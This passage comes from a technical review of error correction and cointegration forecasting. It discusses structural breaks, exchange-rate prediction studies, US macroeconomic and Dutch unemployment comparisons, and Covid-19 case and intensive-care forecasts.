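When the long-run relation has not changed, the old observations are still valid, so an expanding window is usually better than a short rolling one. Castle and colleagues consider a break that changes only the correlation between the explanatory variables. If two of them were almost collinear before the break, their separate coefficients were poorly estimated, and this makes forecasts worse once the variables move apart. In a numerical example with 50 observations, this estimation error adds 9.8 times the variance of the equation's error to the variance of the forecast error. Re-estimating with one added observation from after the break cuts that multiple to 0.5.

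### Modelling the break explicitly

If the forecaster knows the date of a shift, a dummy variable that changes from 0 to 1 on that date gives the relation a new mean. This is equivalent to estimating the new mean only from data after the shift, so the estimate needs enough of those observations to be accurate.

A break in trend is harder to estimate precisely than a shift in level. With ten independent observations since the break, fitting a new slope as well as a new level and extending the line eight periods makes the variance of the estimated equilibrium about 20 times as large as it would be with a new level alone. Unless there is a clear reason to expect the new trend to continue, a level shift is safer.

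Knowing what caused the break can help more than a dummy. For British M1, Castle and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, rising from zero to one, to model how quickly people learned about the new interest-bearing accounts. Plausible estimates of the curve were available within a year of the Act. Adding the curve cut the root mean squared error of forecasts up to eight quarters ahead by 55 per cent. Intercept correction was better for the first three quarters, and the learning curve was better after that.

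Finding the breaks statistically and adding a dummy for each can make forecasts worse. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted an equation for British wage inflation to 1862–2009 data and forecast the next nine years. The root mean squared error was 1.89 percentage points without dummies and 3.36 with them. They attribute such failures to changes in a series' dynamics that look like changes in its intercept. For example, a series with an intercept of 5 and a coefficient of 0.9 on its previous value has a mean of 50. If the coefficient falls to 0.8, the mean falls to 25 with no change in the intercept. A dummy captures the lower mean but leaves the wrong speed of adjustment in the equation.

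Their remedy is to let the coefficient on the previous value change at the same dates. In an equation for British unemployment, this reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for the equation without dummies. For wage inflation, a similar change reduced the error only to 2.59, which was still worse than ignoring the breaks. A simple autoregression had an error of 1.68. Neither equation is a standard two-step error correction model, but both return to an estimated mean and so have the same weakness.

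### Detecting a shift in time

Statistical tests can help decide when a repair is necessary, but most were designed for studying the past. *Oracle Efficient Estimation of Structural Breaks in Cointegrating Regressions* (2020) uses penalised regression to estimate the number and dates of breaks in a long-run relation. *Cointegration by Parts* (2026) identifies when series are cointegrated, including the date a relation ends. *Testing for Smooth Structural Change in Cointegrated Systems* (2026) lets the coefficients of a VECM change gradually and separates changes in the long-run relation from changes in adjustment. Neither of the 2026 papers measures whether acting on the test results improves forecasts.

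A forecaster who runs a test at every new date also risks a false alarm each time. Hendry and Clements note that ordinary tests will almost certainly reject a stable relation eventually, while sequential tests that control this risk are likely to miss real breaks. How quickly a shift can be detected depends mostly on its size. In the M1 example, the expected error in the first quarter was more than three standard deviations, so the problem was visible almost immediately. In the two-series example, a shift of 0.10 moves the average residual by only half a standard deviation. A 5 per cent test on the average residual would need about 15 periods to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, even if the forecaster knew when the shift had begun.

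## Accuracy on economic series

Economists have often tested forecasts of exchange rates, and the no-change forecast has done exceptionally well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, found that at horizons of one to 12 months it was as accurate as any model they estimated. They tested the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, still called this result a puzzle, though researchers claimed to have solved it with several newer methods.

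Exchange rates are likely to be hard to forecast with error correction models because traders set the rates with the future in mind. A currency may be strong today because traders correctly expect its country's output to grow. When output grows, the gap between the exchange rate and the level implied by output closes, and the exchange rate need not move. In that case, the gap predicts output but does not help forecast the exchange rate.

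All the error ratios for exchange rates below divide a model's mean squared error by that of the no-change forecast.

### Mark's long-horizon forecasts

Economic theory supplies candidates for the long-run relation. In the monetary model, a currency's value depends on its country's money supply and output relative to those abroad. Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, regressed the change in the exchange rate over the next h quarters on its current distance from the value implied by this model:

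sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ = α + β(fₜ − sₜ) + error.

Here s is the log exchange rate and f is its implied, or fundamental, value. The equation is an error correction model over several periods at once, without short-run terms, and β is the share of the gap that the exchange rate closes within h quarters. Mark took the coefficients in f from theory, so he did not have to estimate a first step. He used quarterly rates of the US dollar against the Canadian dollar, the German mark, the yen and the Swiss franc from 1973 to 1991, with horizons from one quarter to four years.

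In Mark's *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, both β and R² rose with the horizon, and the out-of-sample forecasts generally beat the no-change forecast at the longer horizons. According to Ince, Molodtsova and Papell, Mark found no systematic evidence of predictability at one quarter, and later work has confirmed this finding.

Slow adjustment would produce this pattern, since β equals 1 − ρʰ in the two-series example. Chance can also produce it, because Mark's sample contains fewer than five separate four-year periods, and successive four-year changes share 15 of their 16 quarters. He allowed for this with a bootstrap, simulating data with an unpredictable exchange rate and checking how strong the regressions looked in those data.

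Kilian (1999), in *Exchange Rates and Monetary Fundamentals*, repeated the analysis for four major exchange rates with a different bootstrap. He found some evidence of predictability but no sign that it was greater at longer horizons. In an earlier version, *Exchange rates and Fundamentals* (1997), he reported that long-horizon tests are no better at detecting a true relation than short-horizon ones. Apparent gains at long horizons therefore more likely came from tests that too often find a relation where none exists.

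In his reply, Kilian also presented evidence that the linear VECM behind these studies is probably misspecified, and that the usual way of constructing bootstrap p-values for long-horizon regressions may be fundamentally flawed. His criticism applies to the inference and does not show that exchange rates are unpredictable. The forecast errors still favoured Mark's model in Mark's sample.

Groen (1999), in *Long horizon predictability of exchange rates*, tested long-horizon forecasts on monthly data from after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates ended. The forecasts had very little predictive power, especially when he extended the test beyond the years that earlier papers had covered. He attributes this to a lack of cointegration between exchange rates and the values the models imply, which would mean that the forecasts relied on a false long-run relation.

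Another possibility is that the relation exists but the adjustment is not linear. *Why is it difficult to beat the random walk forecast of exchange rates?* (Kilian and Taylor, 2003) models adjustment that grows stronger as the gap from the long-run relation widens. It finds strong evidence of predictability two to three years ahead, but none at shorter horizons. A linear equation fitted to such data would overpredict the correction of small gaps and underpredict that of large ones, so its forecasts could be poor on average even if the largest gaps were informative.

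### Error correction against first differences

Mark's regressions do not show whether the gap is more useful than recent changes in money, output or prices. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005), in *Empirical exchange rate models of the nineties*, compared the two directly. They used quarterly data for 1973–2000 on the dollar against the pound, the Canadian dollar, the mark, the Swiss franc and the yen, and tested five theories:

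- Purchasing power parity says that the exchange rate offsets differences in price levels between countries.
- The sticky-price monetary model uses relative money supplies, output, interest rates and inflation.
- The productivity model replaces inflation with relative productivity.
- A composite model combines relative prices with real interest rates, government debt, the terms of trade and foreign assets.
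- Interest parity says that the expected change in the exchange rate equals the interest rate difference.

They estimated the three middle models in two forms. For the error correction form, they estimated the long-run relation with Johansen's method and then regressed the change in the exchange rate over the horizon on the initial gap from that relation. They repeated both steps in every rolling window. Some earlier studies had estimated the long-run relation once from the whole sample, so their forecasts used data from after the forecast date.

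The other form regresses the change in the exchange rate on changes in the fundamentals over the same quarter. To forecast with it, Cheung and colleagues used the actual future values of the fundamentals. They call this "a tremendous informational advantage". The error correction forecasts used only data from before the forecast date.

The published results consist of 216 error ratios, covering two test periods (1987–2000 and 1983–2000) and three horizons. The table gives the median of these ratios for each type of forecast.

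| Forecast | Ratios at each horizon | Median, 1 quarter ahead | Median, 4 quarters ahead | Median, 20 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction, estimated relation | 26 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| First differences, actual future fundamentals | 26 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.93 |
| Purchasing power parity, not estimated | 10 | 9.60 | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| Interest parity, not estimated | 10 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

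Error correction beat first differences in 54 of 78 comparisons matched on theory, currency, period and horizon, without using future values of the fundamentals. Its lead was largest five years ahead. For someone choosing between two forms of the same economic theory, this is reasonably good evidence for the form that uses the gap between a series and its long-run equilibrium.

Error correction was of little help against the no-change forecast. The estimated error correction models beat it, with a ratio below one, in only 11 of 78 cases, the same number as the first-difference models. Across all 216 ratios, no change was significantly better 63 times and an economic model twice, by the Diebold–Mariano test at the 10 per cent level. Both were first-difference forecasts of the mark from the composite model, one quarter ahead, with ratios of 0.56 and 0.69, so no error correction forecast was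 significantly better than no change.

Good results also depended heavily on the period. Five years ahead, the composite error correction model for the mark had a ratio of 2.14 in 1987–2000 but 0.63 in 1983–2000. The first-difference version of the sticky-price model for the Canadian dollar had a ratio of 0.52 in the shorter period and 1.89 in the longer one. These differences are larger than they look because the longer period contains the shorter one.

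Short estimation windows may explain part of the failure at five years. The data start in 1973, so the first window for the longer test period has at most 39 quarters, which give 19 five-year changes, all overlapping. With such a sample, the estimate of the adjustment is extremely noisy, and the first step adds more noise.

### Why parity forecasts fail early and improve later

Purchasing power parity has by far the worst ratio at one quarter and the best at 20 quarters. This is because Cheung and colleagues used the exchange rate that parity implies as the forecast, without estimating an adjustment coefficient. The forecast therefore assumes that the whole gap closes by the target date, even if that date is only three months away.

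For the Canadian dollar, the one-quarter ratio was about 32, so the typical error was almost six times the typical quarterly change in the exchange rate. The gaps were therefore roughly five to seven times that change.

In the two-series example, a forecast that assumes full adjustment has an error variance of hs + v at horizon h, where s is the variance of the shocks to x and v is the variance of the gap. The no-change forecast has an error variance of hs + 2v(1 − ρʰ). Full adjustment is therefore more accurate only if ρʰ, the share of the gap expected to remain after h periods, is below one half, which means the horizon is longer than the gap's half-life.

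Suppose the gap from parity has a standard deviation of 15 per cent and a half-life of four years, and the fundamental value changes by a random 1 per cent each quarter. The typical quarterly change in the exchange rate is then about 4.5 per cent. The table compares the median results for purchasing power parity with those implied by this example, and also gives the ratio for a forecast that uses the correct speed of adjustment.

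| Quarters ahead | Median ratio in the tests | Full adjustment in the example | Correct partial adjustment in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.60 | 11.3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The example comes close to the actual pattern. It shows that a ratio of ten at one quarter can occur even when the long-run relation is real, if a forecaster has used that relation badly. It doesn't prove that parity holds, because the numbers are assumptions and the five currencies share the dollar's swings.

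It also suggests that short-horizon tests could not settle the question. With the correct speed of adjustment, using the gap would reduce the one-quarter error variance by only 2 per cent. The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic would reach 1.96 only with about 750 quarterly forecasts, or nearly 190 years of data. The five-year gain is much larger, but the data contain very few separate five-year periods to confirm it. In the 1983–2000 tests, parity's ratio at 20 quarters was 0.41 for the mark, 0.63 for the pound and the Swiss franc, 0.83 for the yen and 1.17 for the Canadian dollar, and none of the ratios below one was statistically significant.

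Interest parity also did better at five years, with ratios from 0.57 for the yen to 1.49 for the Swiss franc. Cheung and colleagues group it with the error correction forecasts, but it adds the interest rate difference for the relevant maturity to the current exchange rate, so it is closer to a random walk whose drift comes from the bond market.

### Getting the direction right

A user who only has to choose between two currencies may care more about the direction of the change than its size. Parity did considerably better on direction, predicting it correctly in significantly more than half of the quarters in 18 of 30 cases, again at the 10 per cent level. The first-difference models did so in 21 of 78 cases, and the estimated error correction models in only six of 78. About four of 78 would be expected by chance.

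Cheung and colleagues read the results more favourably for error correction because it accounts for 58 per cent of the successes, but their error correction category also accounts for 64 per cent of the forecasts. Of its 29 successes, 23 came from the two parity conditions. Long-run relations taken from theory did well, mostly at horizons of a year or more, while relations estimated from the data had almost no success.

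Even parity's record is weaker than it appears. Five years ahead, it correctly predicted the direction of the Canadian dollar in 34 of 36 forecasts in 1987–2000. The significance test treats these forecasts as 36 independent trials, but they overlap so much that they cover fewer than three separate five-year periods. A single long depreciation could produce most of the 34 correct forecasts. The forecasts also predicted changes that were much too large, and their mean squared error was 57 per cent higher than that of a no-change forecast.

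A third criterion was whether the forecasts were cointegrated with the outcomes, meaning that they kept a stable long-run relation with the exchange rate. This is less demanding, since such a forecast can still be inaccurate on most dates. Of the two estimated forms, error correction met the criterion for 29 of 78 series and first differences for 28, a little over a third in each case.

### Revised and real-time data

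Statistical offices revise figures for money and output, sometimes years later. Testing a model on today's figures therefore gives it information that a forecaster at the time did not have. A true real-time test uses data vintages, which are the figures as they stood on each forecast date. The results of Mark and of Cheung and colleagues come from later data sets, so they are for simulated forecasts, not forecasts made at the time.

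Faust, Rogers and Wright (2001), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting*, collected dozens of vintages of the OECD's *Main Economic Indicators* and computed standard models' forecasts with each one, again using a random walk as the benchmark. Mark's favourable long-horizon results for the mark and the yen appeared only in vintages from a two-year window around the one he had used. Later revisions undid about a third of his model's improvement over the random walk. Extending the sample by a few years also had large effects.

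Faust and colleagues found that the models consistently forecast better with the original figures than with the fully revised ones. A plausible reason is that traders at the time reacted to the figures they had. Even so, the version of the study published in 2003 did not find that the models beat the random walk.

They also tested the assumption that actual future fundamentals help a model. Forecasts were sometimes better with the Federal Reserve staff's predictions of the fundamentals than with the values that later occurred. Cheung and colleagues may therefore have given first differences a smaller advantage than they thought, which would make error correction's 54 wins in 78 less impressive.

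The outcome of a forecast test can depend on how "no change" is defined. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, surveyed earlier studies that forecast monthly or quarterly average exchange rates and found that none had compared these forecasts with the traditional random walk benchmark. It also found no real-time tests for effective exchange rates, which average a currency's value against several others, so it assembled daily vintages to make such tests possible.

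The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose the daily rate is a random walk with shocks of variance σ², and a month has m trading days. A forecaster who predicts next month's average with this month's average has an error variance of

σ²(2m² + 1)/(3m).

A forecaster who uses the last daily rate has

σ²(m + 1)(2m + 1)/(6m).

With 21 trading days in a month, the error variance is 14.0σ² for the no-change forecast from last month's average and 7.5σ² for the one from the last daily rate, a ratio of 0.54. A model that only repeats the last daily rate would therefore appear to cut the error variance by 46 per cent, even though changes in the exchange rate are unpredictable in this example. When the target is an average, an error correction model has to beat the no-change forecast from the last daily rate, because beating last month's average may only show that the model used more recent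 data.

### American output, employment and prices

For most macroeconomic series, a fitted autoregression is a more demanding benchmark than a no-change forecast, because growth and inflation tend to persist. Smeekes and Wijler used an autoregression as the benchmark when they compared forecasts of eight monthly American series. Four are real series (personal income, manufacturing and trade sales, industrial production and employment) and four are price indices. The data run from July 1972 to October 2018 and come from FRED-MD, a standard collection of more than a hundred American series. Smeekes and Wijler do not mention using data vintages, so they presumably tested the forecasts on revised data.

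Each model was estimated on rolling ten-year windows and used to forecast 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. That gives more than 400 forecasts at the shortest horizon, far more than in the exchange rate tests. Within each window, a linear trend was removed from every series and added back to the forecast. The equilibrium gap therefore measures deviations from a ten-year trend, and every forecast is partly a trend extrapolation.

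Several of the methods come in pairs, one with the long-run relation and one without:

- Johansen's VECM of the eight series corresponds to a VAR in changes.
- The factor-augmented error correction model corresponds to a factor-augmented VAR in changes. Both add four common factors from the whole data set.
- SPECS corresponds to a penalised regression that leaves out the lagged levels.

The comparison also included two penalised VECMs, from Liang and Schienle and from Wilms and Croux, each with 25 series.

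Smeekes and Wijler judge the results with a 90 per cent model confidence set, which is the group of methods that the data cannot rule out as the best at that confidence level. A method can belong to the set because the errors are too noisy to exclude it, so exclusion is more informative than membership. The table summarises the findings.

| Series | One month ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
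| Income, sales and industrial production | Almost all methods remained in the set, including the autoregression | Factor models and penalised VECMs did well, but the long-run relation gave no clear advantage |
| Employment | The autoregression and the factor-augmented VAR in changes were best | Only the factor-augmented VAR in changes remained in the set |
| Four price indices | Penalised methods with many series did relatively poorly | Single-equation methods and Johansen's VECM did well, and penalised VECMs did poorly |

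The confidence set never excluded the autoregression at one month, but it did for four of the eight series at 12 months. The six-month results were similar to those for 12 months. Simple extrapolation therefore became easier to beat as the horizon grew, but the methods that beat it were often ones that ignored the gap.

The results are clearest for employment. A year ahead, only the factor-augmented VAR in changes remained in the set, and its error correction counterpart was excluded. The common factors evidently contained useful information about employment, but adding the long-run relation made the forecasts worse, possibly because the relation between employment and the rest of the economy shifted during those decades. The comparison does not test this explanation.

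For income, sales and production, the benefit came from using more series. Factor models did better than models of the eight series alone, whether or not they included a gap, and the penalised VECMs also did well. Wilms and Croux had found that penalised VECMs outperformed Johansen's method, but this advantage did not extend to prices, where his VECM of eight series gave good forecasts and the penalised systems did not.

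The choice of factors did not explain the mixed results for factor-augmented error correction. Smeekes and Wijler selected the number of factors with information criteria instead of fixing it at four, but this did not improve the forecasts. Adding a stationary factor did not help either.

### How many times to difference prices

The choice between treating a series as I(1) or I(2) can matter more for its forecast than the long-run relation. FRED-MD's official classification treats the price indices as I(2), which means that they need differencing twice to become stationary and that inflation has no fixed mean. In a separate comparison of models without long-run relations, Smeekes and Wijler found that treating three of the price series as I(1) instead brought substantial gains at 12 months but made little difference at one month.

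A simple case shows why the horizon matters. Suppose prices rose by 0.5 per cent last month and have risen by 0.2 per cent a month on average. If inflation has no fixed mean, the simplest forecast keeps it at 0.5 per cent a month, and prices rise by about 6 per cent over the next year. If inflation returns to its average at once, prices rise by 2.4 per cent. The two forecasts differ by 0.3 percentage points after one month and by 3.6 points after 12 months.

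One automatic procedure classified every series except one as I(1) and did well on prices for this reason. Smeekes and Wijler call the result a "lucky shot", since the procedure was always somewhat worse on the real series. Misclassifying variables other than the target did less harm, because a model with many predictors averages over the errors. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on the target series' order of differencing.

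The autoregressive benchmark followed the official classification, so its forecasts of prices a year ahead were probably less accurate than another univariate model could have produced. An error correction model that beat the benchmark on prices may have done so partly for this reason.

The error correction models also used changes in the official I(2) series. For prices, they could therefore use long-run relations between inflation rates but not between price levels, such as those of producer and consumer prices. The gap neither helped nor hurt single-equation forecasts of prices, but this does not rule out a benefit from relations between price levels.

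### Dutch unemployment and Google searches

The second application estimates Dutch unemployment for the current month, before the official figure appears. Google publishes the popularity of search terms within days, while the statistical office needs weeks to process its surveys. Smeekes and Wijler combined monthly unemployment for 2004–2017 with 87 series of unemployment-related searches. They estimated the models on rolling windows of 100 months, which left 64 months for testing. The benchmark was again an autoregression.

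All but one of the methods had a lower mean squared error than the autoregression, but none of the differences was statistically significant. These methods also had an advantage unrelated to long-run relations, because they used searches from the current month and the autoregression could not.

The more relevant comparison is between models that use the same searches. SPECS was always at least as accurate as its counterparts without lagged levels, and so was a version that replaced the individual searches with common factors, but the differences were marginal. *An Automated Approach Towards Sparse Single-Equation Cointegration Modelling* says the same application confirms the method's "strong practical performance", which is generous given such small differences. Including the levels also gave better results in the paper's simulations, where the series really were cointegrated.

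Different tests classified unemployment as stationary, I(1) or I(2), but this disagreement had little effect on accuracy. The target month had already ended, so errors about the long-run behaviour of the series had no time to build up.

The result suggests that levels can help even at a horizon of zero, although a forecast of next month's unemployment could not use that month's searches. The gains for euro-area unemployment described earlier were larger, but unlike the Dutch comparison, they do not isolate the value of the long-run relation.

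## Accuracy on epidemic series

Epidemic series often lag behind another series. People test positive before they enter hospital, and a virus reaches some countries weeks before others. A forecaster can therefore use values of the leading series that have already been observed, which is rarely possible for exchange rates or employment. But testing, treatment and behaviour can change within weeks, and the long-run relation between the series then changes too.

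### Aligning countries by epidemic time

Medeiros and colleagues date each country's Covid-19 count from its 100th confirmed case. France reached that point on 29 February 2020 and Brazil on 14 March, so Brazil is 14 days behind France on this scale. A forecaster predicting Brazil's counts 14 days ahead already has the matching French counts. Spain reached its 100th case on 2 March, 12 days before Brazil, so Spanish data would cover only the first 12 of those 14 days.

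Medeiros and colleagues tested the method on 45 countries that had at least 10 million people and 30,000 reported cases by the end of 2020. Each had at least six other countries 14 or more days ahead of it. Forecasts for a country began once it had 20,000 cases and ran to mid-2021. On each date, they used the latest 28 days of data and gave recent days more weight by repeating the last four observations. The latest entered four times, and the number fell steadily for the three before it. They then applied the two-step lasso method to the log cumulative counts, chose the penalty with the BIC, and multiplied the exponential of each forecast by a correction factor estimated from the residuals. For deaths, they regressed the death count on the case count.

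One day ahead, repeating the recent observations lowered the average error for cases by 13 per cent in Brazil and 19 per cent in Portugal, but it made forecasts of Mexican deaths slightly worse. Medeiros and colleagues describe this weighting only for the error correction model. If the benchmarks weighted all 28 days equally, part of the model's advantage comes from the weighting rather than the gap.

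The alignment is questionable after the first wave. It fixes the lag between two countries based on early 2020, but most of the forecasts are for later months, and the 28-day window lets only the coefficients adapt. Seasons, lockdowns and new variants affected countries at different times, so there is no obvious reason for a Brazilian wave in 2021 to follow an Italian one by the same number of days.

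### Results for 45 countries

The main benchmark is an autoregression in changes, and the second is a quadratic trend. The table gives the median, across countries, of each method's mean absolute percentage error divided by the autoregression's. "Average" is the mean of the error correction and autoregressive forecasts.

| Days ahead | Cases: error correction | Cases: quadratic trend | Cases: average | Deaths: error correction | Deaths: quadratic trend | Deaths: average |
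|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 2.69 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

For cases, error correction was less accurate than the autoregression in more than nine countries out of ten at one day ahead. It was somewhat better from three to about nine days ahead and worse again at two weeks. Results varied widely between countries, and at five days the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.72 to 1.09. Averaged over all 14 horizons, error correction was more accurate than the autoregression in 51 per cent of countries.

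Simple models of the gap also produce the largest gain at a middle horizon, but only when x is as hard to forecast as y's trend. Here the forecaster knows x for all 14 days. With x known, the typical error in the earlier two-series example would be 0.75 times that of the best univariate model one period ahead, 0.53 times at eight periods and 0.44 times at 14. The ratio keeps falling because shocks to x no longer cause any error. In the actual tests, the ratio rose after the fifth day, probably because the relation between countries changed during the forecast period or because 28 days were too few to estimate it well. Medeiros and colleagues warn that forecasts may worsen for a few days after a structural break.

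Error correction did much better on deaths, beating the autoregression in 65.5 per cent of countries on average. But those forecasts come from a regression on cases. Deaths lag cases, so some of the gain may come from that lag rather than from the countries further along in the epidemic.

Medeiros and colleagues also checked whether vaccination affected the two models' relative accuracy. For each country, they regressed the log ratio of the models' errors on the share of people fully vaccinated. In most countries they found no significant effect.

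### Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Portugal

Four countries were studied in more detail. The last two columns of the table give the average percentage errors of forecasts of cumulative cases 14 days ahead.

| Country | Error ratio, 1 day | Error ratio, 5 days | Error ratio, 14 days | Error correction, per cent | Autoregression, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 3.94 | 6.40 |
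| Chile | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 3.99 | 5.22 |
| Mexico | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.41 | 4.16 |
| Portugal | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 5.18 | 4.17 |

Most of the gains in Brazil, Chile and Mexico were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. But all three rank among the best quarter of the 45 countries at five and 14 days, so the detailed results alone give too favourable an impression of the method.

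The results for deaths were similar. Beyond one day, error correction was more accurate in Brazil and Mexico, with ratios of 0.77 and 0.45 at two weeks. In Portugal it was less accurate at every horizon, with a ratio above two at one day. Chile's ratios at long horizons were close to zero because of the single extreme autoregressive forecast mentioned earlier. Without that forecast, Chile's ratios beyond one day were between 0.30 and 0.87. An autoregression in changes can produce such a forecast when its estimated coefficient is close to or above one and the latest count contains a large jump. Capping the coefficient would prevent most of these failures and make the benchmark stronger.

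Average errors can also rank the models differently from day-by-day comparisons. In Portugal, error correction was closer to the outcome than the autoregression on more than half of the days at every horizon, yet its average error was larger at horizons of seven days or more. A minority of large errors must have outweighed its small gains on the other days. In Brazil, most of error correction's advantage came from the first 100 days, when cases were accelerating and the autoregression did very badly.

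### Percentage errors on cumulative counts

Medeiros and colleagues forecast the total number of cases since the epidemic began, with an error of 3.94 per cent two weeks ahead. Most of those cases had already happened when they made the forecast, which helps keep the percentage error small.

Suppose a country has had a million cases and is recording 10,000 new ones a day. A forecast of 5,000 a day for the next week is wrong by half. The total after a week is 1,070,000 and the forecast misses it by 35,000, an error of 3.3 per cent. If the country had already had five million cases, the same mistake would be an error of 0.7 per cent. The percentage error in the total therefore tends to fall over time even if the forecasts of new cases do not improve. This may partly explain why the errors of both models fell during the epidemic.

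If a cumulative total grows by 1 per cent a day, an error of 3.94 per cent in the total after 14 days equals 30 per cent of the new cases in that period. The second figure would be more useful to a hospital manager planning beds, because the total includes patients who recovered months ago.

The choice of total or new cases doesn't change the error ratio on any single date, since both models' percentage errors have the same denominator, but it does affect averages over time. Early in an epidemic the total is small, so a given error is a large percentage of it and early dates count heavily in the average. This favours error correction in Brazil, where its best results came early. Mean squared error in the number of cases gives most weight to the dates with the largest absolute errors, which will often be during big waves.

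By that measure, error correction did worse. Its median ratio for cases was 1.52 at one day, 0.95 at five days and 1.62 at 14 days. For deaths, the ratios were 0.66 at five days and 0.92 at 14. A measure based on medians, which is robust to outliers, gave almost the same results for cases as percentage errors did, with ratios of 0.89 at five days and 1.10 at 14. (The paper prints the same case results for mean absolute error as for mean squared error, so its figures for mean absolute error are unreliable.)

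The comparison omits the simplest way to extrapolate a cumulative count, which is to assume that new cases continue at last week's rate. Including this forecast would have been useful because it is much closer to the no-change benchmark used in other epidemic studies than either the autoregression or the quadratic trend is.

### Averaging the two forecasts

A simple average of the error correction and autoregression forecasts was the most reliable method. From two days ahead onwards, it beat the autoregression in more than three-quarters of countries, for both cases and deaths. Its median ratio for cases stayed near 0.77 even at two weeks, where error correction alone did worse than the autoregression. It also did well on squared errors, with median ratios for cases of 0.85 at one day, 0.56 at five days and 0.80 at 14 days.

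Portugal shows that adding a less accurate forecast can help. At 14 days, the error was 5.18 per cent for error correction and 4.17 per cent for the autoregression, but 3.94 per cent for their average. This happens when the two forecasts often miss in opposite directions. If one has errors with standard deviation 1 and the other k, and the correlation between the errors is r, the error variance of the average is

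(1 + k² + 2rk)/4.

The median results at five days, k = 0.91 and a ratio of 0.77 for the average, imply a correlation of only about 0.3. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different countries. A low correlation is plausible, since one forecast extends the country's own recent growth and the other follows foreign epidemics.

Averaging also limits the damage from a very bad forecast. When the autoregression explodes, the average contains half of its error, and the ratios for the most favourable countries are indeed close to 0.5. At 14 days, the worst tenth of countries had ratios above 1.86 for error correction and above 1.32 for the average. A forecaster who cannot tell in advance whether the relation will hold should therefore prefer the average to either forecast alone.

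### Interval coverage

Medeiros and colleagues simulated forecast intervals with normally distributed errors. In the median country, 8 to 9 per cent of case counts fell outside the 90 per cent intervals and 6 to 7 per cent fell outside the 95 per cent intervals. For deaths, 7 to 8 per cent fell outside the 90 per cent intervals and about 5 per cent fell outside the 95 per cent intervals. The 99 per cent intervals were too narrow.

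The intervals were slightly too wide at 90 per cent and too narrow at 99 per cent, which suggests that most errors were small but extreme ones were more common than a normal distribution would predict. Coverage also differed between countries. In forecasts twelve days ahead, a tenth of countries had more than 9 per cent of case counts outside their 95 per cent intervals. Medeiros and colleagues suggest resampling past errors instead of assuming normality.

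### Intensive care in Lombardy

In *A bivariate prediction approach for adapting the health care system response*, Berta, Paruolo and colleagues (2020) forecast the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care in Lombardy, the first Italian region with a large outbreak. As the leading series, they used the number of patients in hospital with symptoms, the group from which most intensive-care patients come. They fitted a VECM in logs with three past changes of each series, estimating it in two steps.

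With data up to 29 March 2020, the long-run coefficient was 0.74, so a 10 per cent increase in hospital patients was associated with an increase of about 7 per cent in intensive care patients. The adjustment coefficient was −0.28 for intensive care and 0.69 for hospital patients. If the effects of past changes are ignored, 21 per cent of a departure from the long-run relationship remained after one day (1 − 0.28 − 0.74 × 0.69). Most of the adjustment came through the hospital count, so a forecaster had to model the two series jointly and could not treat hospital patients as an independent input.

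Berta and colleagues tried four versions of the model, which differed in their constants and trends. They report average errors of 1 to 5 per cent a week for the best version. But the best version changed from week to week, and they identified it after seeing the outcomes. They suggest choosing the version that did best in the previous week. The table applies that rule to their published results. The ratios compare the average error over the following seven days with that of a no-change forecast.

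| Weeks of data | Best version | Previous week's best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | not available | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 4.16 | 5.32 |

The rule would have worked well while patient numbers were rising quickly. In the last week, the number of intensive-care patients levelled off at about 1,380. A no-change forecast was then off by about 1 per cent, while the error correction forecasts were off by 4 to 6 per cent.

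Berta and colleagues argue that errors on a plateau matter little because hospitals don't need to change their capacity then. An error of 4 per cent was about 55 beds, which is small for a region that expanded from 842 to about 1,755 beds. Still, managers do not know when a plateau has begun. With a forecast that showed it, they would have known they could stop adding beds.

### Six regions and broken trends

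The same team later extended the data to early August 2020 and studied four Italian regions, including Lombardy, together with Scotland and Paris. Treatment and admission rules changed over those months, so Berta and colleagues allowed the constant and the trend in the first step to break at several dates. They write the long-run relation as

IC* = gₜ × Hʷ,

where H is the number of hospital patients and IC* the implied number in intensive care. The exponent w is the long-run coefficient in logs, and gₜ follows the broken trend. The last column of the table shows how far the trend moved, as the highest estimate of gₜ divided by the lowest.

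| Region | Long-run coefficient | Adjustment, intensive care | Adjustment, hospital patients | Highest gₜ / lowest gₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 0.53 | −0.26 | 0.16 | 48 |
| Emilia-Romagna | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Piedmont | 0.49 | −0.56 | 0.17 | 7 |
| Veneto | 0.95 | −0.76 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Scotland | 1.40 | −0.91 | 0.14 | 115 |
| Paris | 1.08 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 2 |

The number of intensive-care patients adjusts in every region, which is what a forecaster of that series needs. The number of hospital patients shows a significant response only in Lombardy and Paris, and in Paris that response widens the gap.

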